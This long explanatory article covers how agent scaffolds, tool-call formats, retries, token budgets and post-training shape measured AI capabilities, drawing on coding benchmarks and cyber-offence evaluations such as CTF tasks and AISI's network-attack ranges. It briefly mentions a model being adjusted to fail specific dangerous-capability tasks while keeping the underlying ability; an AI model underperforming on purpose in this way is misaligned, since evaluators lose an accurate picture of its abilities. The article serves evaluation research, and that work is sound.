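# Agent scaffolds, tool access and post-training in measuring what AI models can do

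## What scaffolds, tool calls and elicitation are

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. By itself, it can explain how to repair a broken web server but can't log in to one. An agent is a system that works through a task over many steps with little human direction. To turn a model into an agent, a developer wraps it in a second program called a scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness". The scaffold presents tools to the model, finds tool requests in the model's output, executes them, returns the results and controls when the run ends. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) defines "scaffold" in nearly these terms.

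Companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test agents to learn whether a model could, for instance, break into computer networks or run long technical projects without help. Such a test always scores a model and a scaffold together. The two are often built by different organisations, and the model's training has already shaped how it behaves, including how it calls tools. A poor score can come from a weak model or from a bad fit between a capable model and an unfamiliar scaffold.

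### One pass through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the inner workings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, closely enough to follow a single pass. Suppose a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, which holds general instructions, the user's request, some facts about the machine such as the current folder, and a schema for each tool. A tool schema gives the tool's name, its arguments and their types. Simplified, the schema for the shell tool, which runs commands on the machine, looks like this:

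```
{"name": "shell",
 "description": "Run a command and return what it prints",
 "parameters": {
     "command": {"type": "array"},
     "workdir": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["command"]}
```

The model receives all this as text and continues it. The continuation may include some reasoning and then a tool call:

```
{"type": "function_call", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "cat README.md"},
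 "call_id": "call_1"}
```

The command `cat` prints a file, so this call asks for the contents of the README. Nothing has happened on the machine yet, because the model has only produced more text. A parser has to find the call in that text, match it to a schema and extract the arguments. (Bolin's example has a small mismatch in it: the schema declares the command as a list, and the call supplies a single string. The post is probably simplifying, but a parser that enforced the schema to the letter would reject the call.) If the call passes, the scaffold runs the command and appends the result to the history, with a label that ties it to the call:

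```
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
 "output": "(the text of the file)"}
```

The scaffold then sends the whole history back to the model, with new items added after the old prompt, and the next pass begins. A long task may take hundreds of passes. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, so the scaffold also has to keep the history within that limit. When the history grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

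Parsers differ in how they identify tool calls. OpenAI's server hands Codex each call as a structured record, so the scaffold doesn't have to search raw text. Some models mark their calls with special tokens learned in training, and some servers use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. Other scaffolds parse plain text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had to do this in 2025 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which did not natively support function calls. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, the evaluators instructed the model to put its commands in fenced code blocks, and the scaffold executed the first block in each response and discarded everything after it. A parser also needs a rule for output it cannot read, such as returning an error message and letting the model try again, or ending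 the run.

In Codex, the loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. This suits a programmer at a keyboard, because the message is usually an answer or a question. In an unattended test, nobody is there to reply, so a model that pauses to ask for approval effectively ends its attempt, unless the scaffold is written to tell it to continue.

### What training adds

A base model has only learned to predict text. Given a tool schema, it may continue with a plausible call, another schema or a forum discussion about schemas. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after initial training. It includes extra computing power at answer time among those techniques, but "post-training" here refers only to training.

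Post-training of agents has two main steps. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples of good output and trains the model to imitate them. For an agent, each example is a trajectory, the full record of a run with its reasoning, tool calls and results. Thangarajah and colleagues ran an open-weight model, GLM-4.7, inside Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold on real software bugs, then used the records of the 576 runs whose repairs passed verification as training data. A model that imitates these records learns something about fixing bugs, along with Claude Code's tool names and its usual order of work.

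In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. The developer has the model try a task many times, scores each attempt (for example, by running a program's tests) and adjusts the model to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. If the task needs tools, these attempts also take place in a scaffold, because the model needs a loop around it to use tools. No human has to demonstrate a successful approach, so the model can learn whatever works with the tools it has.

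Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can overfit a model to one particular scaffold. The project page *Mini SWE Agent* recommends mini-swe-agent, a very small scaffold, to people who want to avoid this when training models.

### Six scaffolds

The simplest common scaffold design is named after *ReAct* (2022), a paper in which language models alternated between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. METR uses the name for a plain general-purpose scaffold in which the model repeatedly takes an action and gets the result.

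Mini-swe-agent is even simpler. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, its only tool is the shell, each command runs independently of the last, and every step adds to one linear history. It does not need a model's tool-calling interface. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how it parsed commands out of the model's response.

Codex is also a simple loop, though METR notes that it has a more sophisticated file-editing tool and much more elaborate prompts than METR's own scaffolds. OpenAI publishes the code, and Bolin explains that Codex comes with separate instructions for particular models.

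Claude Code is Anthropic's counterpart to Codex. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. It also lists subagents, which are helper agents that work in their own context windows and return a summary. Claude Code has a mode in which the model explores and proposes a plan before it edits any source files. Codex and Claude Code are both native scaffolds, which are scaffolds that a developer ships for its own models.

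*OpenHands* (2024) describes an open-source system in which the agent works through a small set of general actions meant to cover most of what a human software engineer does. Each action returns an observation. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) documents a later redesign that separates the core from the tools and from the environment where commands run. Thangarajah and colleagues describe OpenHands as the main environment in which open projects collect trajectories for fine-tuning.

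METR's Triframe uses more computation on each step. An advisor proposes a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and raters compare the proposals before the scaffold executes the best one. In the version for DeepSeek-R1, the model wrote one plan, three candidate commands that followed it and three that ignored it. It then scored each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average score. METR first developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

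### The tasks

Autonomy tasks test whether an agent can plan, use a command line and correct itself in response to what happens. METR's suites test skills in software engineering, AI research and cyberattacks, and a program scores the result. The tasks in the DeepSeek-R1 evaluation took human experts between five minutes and eight hours.

METR condenses results on such tasks into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, which one can write as

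```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log h − log t)))
```

where *t* is the human time for a task, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The number measures difficulty. It does not give the time for which an agent can run unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Since May 2026 METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current suite cannot measure them well.

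SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies tests it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because many of the remaining problems have tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models have seen some of the answers in training. These are serious objections to ranking models by their scores, but they matter less when a researcher compares two scaffolds using the same model, since the model's memory and the faulty tests stay the same. A memorised answer could still hide a difference between the scaffolds that fresh problems would show.

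Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from security competitions. The agent must exploit a weakness in a program, website or network to recover a secret string, the flag, which proves that the attack worked.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists careful prompts, access to tools, agent scaffolds, groups of model instances that critique one another, and generating several answers and keeping the best. METR's DeepSeek-R1 report applies the word to changes in the scaffold, while the example guidelines for evaluators in METR (2024) also call for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The broader meaning is more useful here because it covers improvements that come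 from the model itself as well as from the program around it.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would obtain. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, relate it to what the evaluator Apollo Research calls the "evals gap", the difference between what a model can do and what a naive tester sees it do. Evaluators can see the elicitation gap only once someone obtains the better score, and METR concedes that no evaluator can prove a given elicitation method to be the best possible. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* similarly notes that a pass rate alone does not indicate how many more tasks the same model would solve after further engineering.

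In a test of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high, because a company may release a model based on it. METR's guidelines give three reasons for concern. Someone who steals the model, or downloads it if its developer has published it, can fine-tune it. Even without fine-tuning, users of a widely deployed model will try far more prompts and tools than any evaluator can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. A companion report (METR, 2024) therefore discusses adding a safety margin to measured scores to allow for improvements made after the test.

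More elicitation does not always make a measurement more accurate, because an evaluator can tune a scaffold so closely to practice tasks that the gains do not carry over to other tasks. AISI also points out that attackers differ in skill, expertise and computing power, so the right amount of elicitation depends partly on which attackers the evaluator has in mind.

METR's guidelines divide the failures that remain after basic elicitation into spurious failures, "real" failures and "tradeoffs". Spurious failures have easy, general fixes and little to do with underlying ability. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse or wait for a confirmation that won't come. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators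 should work on them with practice tasks but still count them as failures in the final score. Tradeoffs fall between the two, because a correction that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. METR had not tested this scheme experimentally and called its recommendations informed guesses.

The causes METR lists for spurious failures include poor scaffolding and too little fine-tuning for agency. Often a change to either the scaffold or the training can fix the same failure. If a model keeps writing calls that the parser rejects, an evaluator can rewrite the parser, or the developer can train the model on the format. If it submits answers without checking them, a reminder in the scaffold may help, and so may further training. The repaired run looks much the same either way, and it doesn't show whether the scaffold revealed an ability or added one. A reminder to check also does little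 for a model that never learned to check its work. When a scaffold raises a score, it is therefore unclear how much of the gain depends on the developer's training.

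## How loops, tools and retries raise scores, with evidence from cyber tasks

Researchers can measure what a scaffold contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the program around it. The best-controlled experiments use coding tasks, where benchmarks have hundreds of problems and automatic tests check each solution. Cyber tasks matter more for safety, but cyber studies usually have fewer tasks, and many change the model along with the scaffold.

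### Feedback from execution

A model that has to write a complete bug fix or exploit in one response must get every detail right without running anything. A loop lets it run a first version, read the error and revise. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes an early example of how much an agent's design can matter. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, had reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, a classic kind of memory error, and 24% on advanced memory corruption. Google's Project Zero raised those figures to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. Because Project Zero made several changes together, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

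*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. Among runs with the same scaffold, programming language and length, those in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This held for all three models. It is only a correlation, and a model may be more likely to test its code when it has already found a good fix.

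Feedback can also come from the grader. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, it added 16.0 points with the signal and 12.7 without it. The signal made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

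Whether a test should reveal if an attempt succeeded depends on the task. An attacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked, but someone working on an unanswered research question has nobody to check their early guesses.

### Better tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold with a fixed loop and exchanged its other parts one at a time. One comparison gave the models either the shell alone or the shell plus separate tools for reading, editing and searching files and fetching web pages. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, on SWE-bench Verified and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The success rates, in per cent, were:

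| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The extra tools more than doubled the smallest model's scores. The largest model did slightly better with only the shell, and its runs cost 53% less on SWE-bench Verified and 30% less on Terminal-Bench, apparently because it combined several operations in each shell command. With only the shell, Mistral's model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified and gained nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench. The gain amounts to six tasks and is not statistically significant. The evidence for the loss is much stronger, since a third of the model's shell-only runs on SWE-bench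 Verified ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with all the tools.

The toolsets differed in error checking as well as in the number of tools, because the file tools came with automatic checks after each edit and the shell did not. Even so, an evaluator who chose a toolset by testing it on one of these models could easily choose badly for another.

### Managing a full context window

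A long run fills the model's context window with old file listings and test logs. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) measured the effect of clearing some of this away. The control version of the scaffold kept the full conversation and ended the run when it no longer fit. The treatment version began to shorten old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the newest four results whole and cut the others more severely as they aged. It also detected repeated failures and prompted the model to try something different, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

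Both versions ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt had 480 seconds and a context window of 20,480 tokens, very small by current standards (a token is a word or a piece of one). The control solved 43 tasks. The treatment solved 72, including 34 that the control did not, but missed five that the control solved. Without retuning, the same treatment raised the number of tasks solved from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron.

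With more room, the advantage shrank and then vanished:

| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The control version solved 59 fewer tasks in the tight window than in the wide one, and the treatment recovered 29 of them. (This is a rough comparison, because Lewis collected the results for the different windows at different times.) SWE-Bench Pro showed the same pattern. In a tight window, the control solved 31 of 316 tasks and the treatment solved 72, while in the wide window they solved 101 and 99. A third benchmark, FeatureBench, fits the pattern less well, because the treatment raised the average share of required tests that passed from 23.9% to 30.7% even in the wide window, although each version completely solved only five tasks.

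There are reasons to discount the headline gain somewhat. Under the tight window, the treatment took about twice as many turns as the control (6,517 against 3,280), mostly because the control's runs stopped early, so the extra solutions took more computing power. Lewis ran each task only once per version and did not test the shortening, the warnings and the command fixes separately. The control is also weaker than everyday scaffolds such as Codex, which compacts its history.

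Fan and colleagues isolate the effect of context management more cleanly by comparing four ways of managing the history with a scaffold that did nothing and let the run fail when the context window overflowed. Averaged over the four models, managing the history added 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Without management, the share of runs that failed from overflow fell from 78.7% with the smallest window to 8.7% with the largest. Overflows can badly distort a score. With the smallest window, the largest model solved 6.4% of tasks without management and between 51% and 58% with it.

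Having some way to shorten the context mattered much more than which method the scaffold used. Replacing old tool results with short stubs did roughly as well as asking the model to write summaries. Both seem to help mainly by letting the run continue long enough for the model to edit and test its code.

### Whole scaffolds often score alike

These experiments remove a mechanism altogether, but evaluators more often have to choose between two complete scaffolds, where the differences are usually smaller. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares scaffolds including Claude Code and mini-swe-agent across seven models. No scaffold led consistently, and no two scaffolds differed when results were averaged over the models. Differences on single models ranged from −14 to +9 points, and one repeat run, taken alone, would have looked like a scaffold effect.

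*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports similar results for two models in three open-source scaffolds. On 50 tasks, the same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

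That last figure understates the scaffold's importance. If one of three scaffolds scored 7 points below the others on every model, and about half of all runs succeeded, the scaffold would still explain only about 0.4% of the variance, because single pass-or-fail outcomes are so noisy. One of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the others. That difference could matter to someone testing only Inkling if its score were near a threshold.

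The two groups of results are compatible. Current scaffolds all run commands and return errors, and most runs fit within a wide context window. Once a scaffold has these basics, switching to another mainly changes the cost.

### Choosing among several proposed actions

A scaffold can sample several candidate actions from the model and execute only the best, as METR's Triframe does. If each proposed action has a 60% chance of being good and a task needs ten good actions in a row, always taking the first proposal succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. With three independent proposals at each step, the chance that at least one is good rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A scaffold that always picks a good action when there is one would then succeed with probability 0.936¹⁰, or about 0.52.

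This is an upper limit. Choosing at random gives no benefit, and in most scaffolds the same model proposes and chooses. If that model is wrong about the problem, it will probably propose the same mistaken idea three times and rate it highly. Bad steps also matter less in real tasks than in the example, since an agent can often undo them.

McFadyen and colleagues found signs that models do not always keep their best work. They normally gave credit if any submission in a run was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. They fell most sharply on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a model that picked among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Choosing among answers is different from choosing among actions, but both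 depend on a model's ability to recognise the better option.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to raise a score is to try again from the start. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten (*p* = 0.1) has a 0.65 chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so it will usually succeed for someone who can run it ten times and recognise which run worked.

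Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. With *n* runs of a task and *c* successes, it is tempting to put *c*/*n* into the formula, but for *k* above 1 the result is too low on average. The unbiased estimator is

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only failures. Any such group is itself a set of *k* independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so the average over every group has the right expected value. With 10 runs and 3 successes, the estimator puts pass@5 at 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. The tempting method gives 0.83.

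Both formulas apply to individual tasks, not to the average across a suite. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks in a suite and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 0.5, and putting that average into the first formula gives a pass@5 of 0.97. The true pass@5 is 0.5, because extra attempts never help with a task whose *p* is zero.

Extra attempts also use tokens, so a fair test compares one long run with several short ones on the same total budget. McFadyen and colleagues did this on five benchmarks. At the full budget, replacing one long run with ten short ones raised the success rate from 0.417 to 0.606 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains were much smaller on the three benchmarks where the agent works in a persistent environment: 0.657 to 0.720 on TerminalBench, 0.673 to 0.701 on SWE-Bench Pro, and 0.625 to 0.653 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On those three,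 splitting the budget helped only when the total was close to the maximum they tested. If an agent needs two million tokens to find and fix a fault, ten runs that each stop after one million will all fail.

### Retries inside a run

Retrying a single call is much cheaper than restarting a run, and it can matter even more. Suppose a task needs 50 valid tool calls and the model malforms 20% of them. If the scaffold allows *r* retries per call and the failures are independent, a call gets through unless all *r* + 1 tries fail, so the run survives with probability

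```
P(survive) = (1 − 0.2^(r + 1))^50
```

| Retries allowed per call | Chance that a call gets through | Chance that the run survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.9984 | 0.92 |

The model is the same in every row. It would seem unable to do the task at all if the scaffold ended the run at the first unreadable call, but would seem to get through nearly every time if the scaffold allowed three retries. Unreadable calls are among the clearest examples of what METR calls spurious failures.

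Real retries are not independent, however. A model may produce a malformed call because it tends to make a certain error, such as using an argument name from a different scaffold, and that tendency remains on the second try. If the scaffold resends the same prompt and always takes the most probable token, the model will normally repeat the mistake. Adding an error message to the prompt often helps, because the message can state what was wrong, but the failed call also stays in the history, where the model may copy it.

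Such dependence can make retries useless. The same 20% of calls might be malformed overall, but with all the failures in one run out of five, perhaps because those tasks require a tool that the model always calls wrongly. Then 80% of runs survive whether the model gets no retries or a hundred. An evaluator who knows only the average error rate can't tell this case from the one in the table. A quick way to check is to measure how often the second try succeeds after the first has failed.

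Scaffolds therefore need a rule for when to stop. Fan and colleagues' scaffold reminds the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical calls that fail.

### Cyber results from 2024 and 2025

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 professional-level CTF tasks and tested eight models on them. The agent ran shell commands in a loop, and with each command the model wrote a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought and a log. The paper then compared four scaffolds on the two strongest models: the original, a version without the written reflection and planning, a version with a more flexible terminal, and a version with web search. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

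| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop with written reasoning | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Commands only | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| More flexible terminal | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Web search | 20.0 | 15.0 |

Each task is worth 2.5 points. With the better terminal, Claude solved one more task and GPT-4o solved three fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra options also add complexity, which a model may or may not handle well. With samples this small, chance could explain most of the differences in the table. Repeated attempts had about as large an effect as any change of scaffold. GPT-4o scored 12.5% with one attempt and 17.5% with three.

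All these scores come from an agent that kept only its last three steps in memory and was limited to 15 turns. Most models were also limited to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. If those limits applied to each turn, an attempt could use at most about 120,000 tokens. Current cyber evaluations allow several hundred times as much.

The best reported GPT-4o score on InterCode-CTF, an older benchmark, more than doubled without a change of model. According to Petrov and Volkov, earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40%. A team at their own organisation, Palisade Research, reached 92% after five weeks of work on a plain agent. The tasks come from a contest for high-school students and took the benchmark's makers an average of 3.5 minutes each, as Zhang and colleagues point out. GPT-4o evidently had most of the skill these tasks require, but the first scaffold failed to bring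 it out. The result does not imply that five weeks of scaffold work would double a score on hard tasks.

In March 2025 Palisade tried a different way to find a model's best performance by opening two hacking competitions to AI teams and offering a total of $7,500 in bounties. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 403 registered teams and 20 challenges, and lasted 48 hours. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best finished 20th, in the top 5%. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges. The best agent solved 20 and finished 859th, close to the top 10%. Many registered teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the best agents placed in the top 13% and top 21%, respectively.

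The agents' scaffolds took very different amounts of work. CAI, the winning agent, had a custom scaffold that took about 500 hours to build. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing agents, and Palisade used off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for CTF challenges. All three solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first competition. In the second, CAI solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code solved 5.

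Much of that last gap arose because about two thirds of the challenges in Cyber Apocalypse required the agent to interact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its set-up to do. The competitions also did not hold the model constant across teams, so their results cannot show how much each scaffold contributed. They do show that outside teams can get good performance quickly and cheaply, and that a single team's result can be far too low for reasons unrelated to the model.

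### Larger token budgets

By 2026 the token budget had become one of the main influences on cyber scores. AISI and the security company Irregular ran older and newer models on their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Each further point therefore cost more than the last, but a full attempt still cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

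AISI later expressed the effect as time horizons, using an 80% probability of success instead of 50%. For the best models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 was 12 hours. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

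Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains why a small budget hits them hardest. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens needed for a first success grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. (AISI's illustration, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, rises faster than those exponents permit, so it is best read loosely.)

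Larger token budgets raise scores less consistently outside cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budgets usual in published tests with even larger ones. Average scores rose by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath, but only by 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. AISI's figure of about 25% for software tasks is consistent with this, because it describes a rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the usual tests on the software benchmarks already allow up to 7 million or 16 million.

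The effect of "more tokens" also combines several mechanisms. In AISI's large cyber runs, the scaffold summarised the history when it grew too long, and the version that McFadyen and colleagues analysed also gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded. A bigger budget therefore allowed more attempts within a run as well as more reasoning. AISI expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

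### Mythos, GPT-5.5 and the cyber ranges

AISI used little scaffolding in its 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. McFadyen and colleagues describe a ReAct-style loop with a shell and Python for their main experiments, and a nearly identical protocol for the cyber data, which include Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the setup behind its time horizons only as a simple agent scaffold, and says that this scaffold and the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens understate what the models can do. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time.

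Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level CTF tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must combine many steps into one attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the range has about 20 machines and that the agent starts with no passwords. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million.

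Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of the same model, which AISI tested by May, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's account later that month gave 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these figures are too imprecise to rank GPT-5.5 against the first version of Mythos Preview.

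Better scaffolds and larger budgets raise scores less once a model nearly always succeeds. With the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest CTF tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The elicitation gap on these tasks had almost closed for both models, and the tasks had become too easy to measure much more of their ability.

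AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a fault in the test infrastructure stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

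The result is limited evidence about attacks on real companies because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the difference between the models, from no successes to success in every completed run, is far larger than any difference between complete scaffolds in the coding studies.

### What the gains assume about the model

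Retries don't help if the model keeps writing invalid calls, and extra tools don't help if it doesn't use them. When Fan and colleagues removed every tool except the shell, 66% of their smallest model's Terminal-Bench runs ended after it had called tools that were no longer available. They also tested a tool that let models recover old results the scaffold had removed from the history. The models hardly ever called it, and success rates were on average 0.36 points lower with it.

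Feedback helps when a model uses it to change its approach. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, models ended 31% of SWE-Bench Pro runs by submitting equivalent answers several times in a row, despite a clear signal that those answers were wrong. Only 0.3% of runs used up the token budget. A larger budget would have made almost no difference, because the models had stopped looking for new solutions long before the tokens ran out. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs used up the budget, so more tokens might still have helped.

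On long runs, a scaffold can also partly make up for a model that stops too early. Without a tool for keeping a written plan, the smallest model in the study by Fan and colleagues ended 69% of its SWE-bench Verified runs before editing anything. With the tool, that share fell to 28%, and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. The largest model in the same family almost always made an edit with or without the tool. For that model, the plan mainly cut costs, and the success rate fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.8%.

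Newer models seem to need less of this help. On all five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues studied, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget into separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long run than with ten short ones. In the cyber tests by AISI and Irregular, newer models kept finding solutions at budgets where older ones had levelled off. The two organisations could not measure how much of this came from the scaffold and how much from the model, but they gave old and new models the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the ability to use a large budget comes from the model.

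## Tool-call formats learned in training

A model writes its tool calls in a format it learned during post-training, and different developers use different formats. When a scaffold requires an unfamiliar format, some models adapt easily and others make frequent errors. In one case, newer models make errors that their predecessors did not.

### How gpt-oss writes a call

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on one of these formats, harmony, and has documented it in full. Anyone who writes their own software to run those models has to reproduce the format.

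Harmony reserves seven special tokens as markers. One opens a message, for instance, and another signals that the model wants to call a tool.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the scaffold offers a weather function. The model does not receive the function's schema as JSON, the notation in which developers usually write it. The server first translates it into something close to TypeScript, a programming language. Without its comments, the translated schema is:

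```
type get_current_weather = (_: {
  location: string,
  format?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;
```

The question mark makes an argument optional. OpenAI advises developers to keep closely to this notation because it makes the model's calls more accurate. The model then writes a line of reasoning, followed by the call, which consists of these parts in this order:

| What the model writes | What it does |
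|---|---|
| A marker that opens a message, then `assistant` | Identifies the model as the author |
| A marker for the channel, then `commentary` | Puts the message in the channel for function calls |
| `to=functions.get_current_weather` | Names the tool |
| A marker for the data type, then `json` | Declares that the arguments are JSON |
| A marker that ends the header | Separates the header from the content |
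| `{"location":"San Francisco"}` | Gives the arguments |
| A marker that requests a tool call | Tells the server to stop generating |

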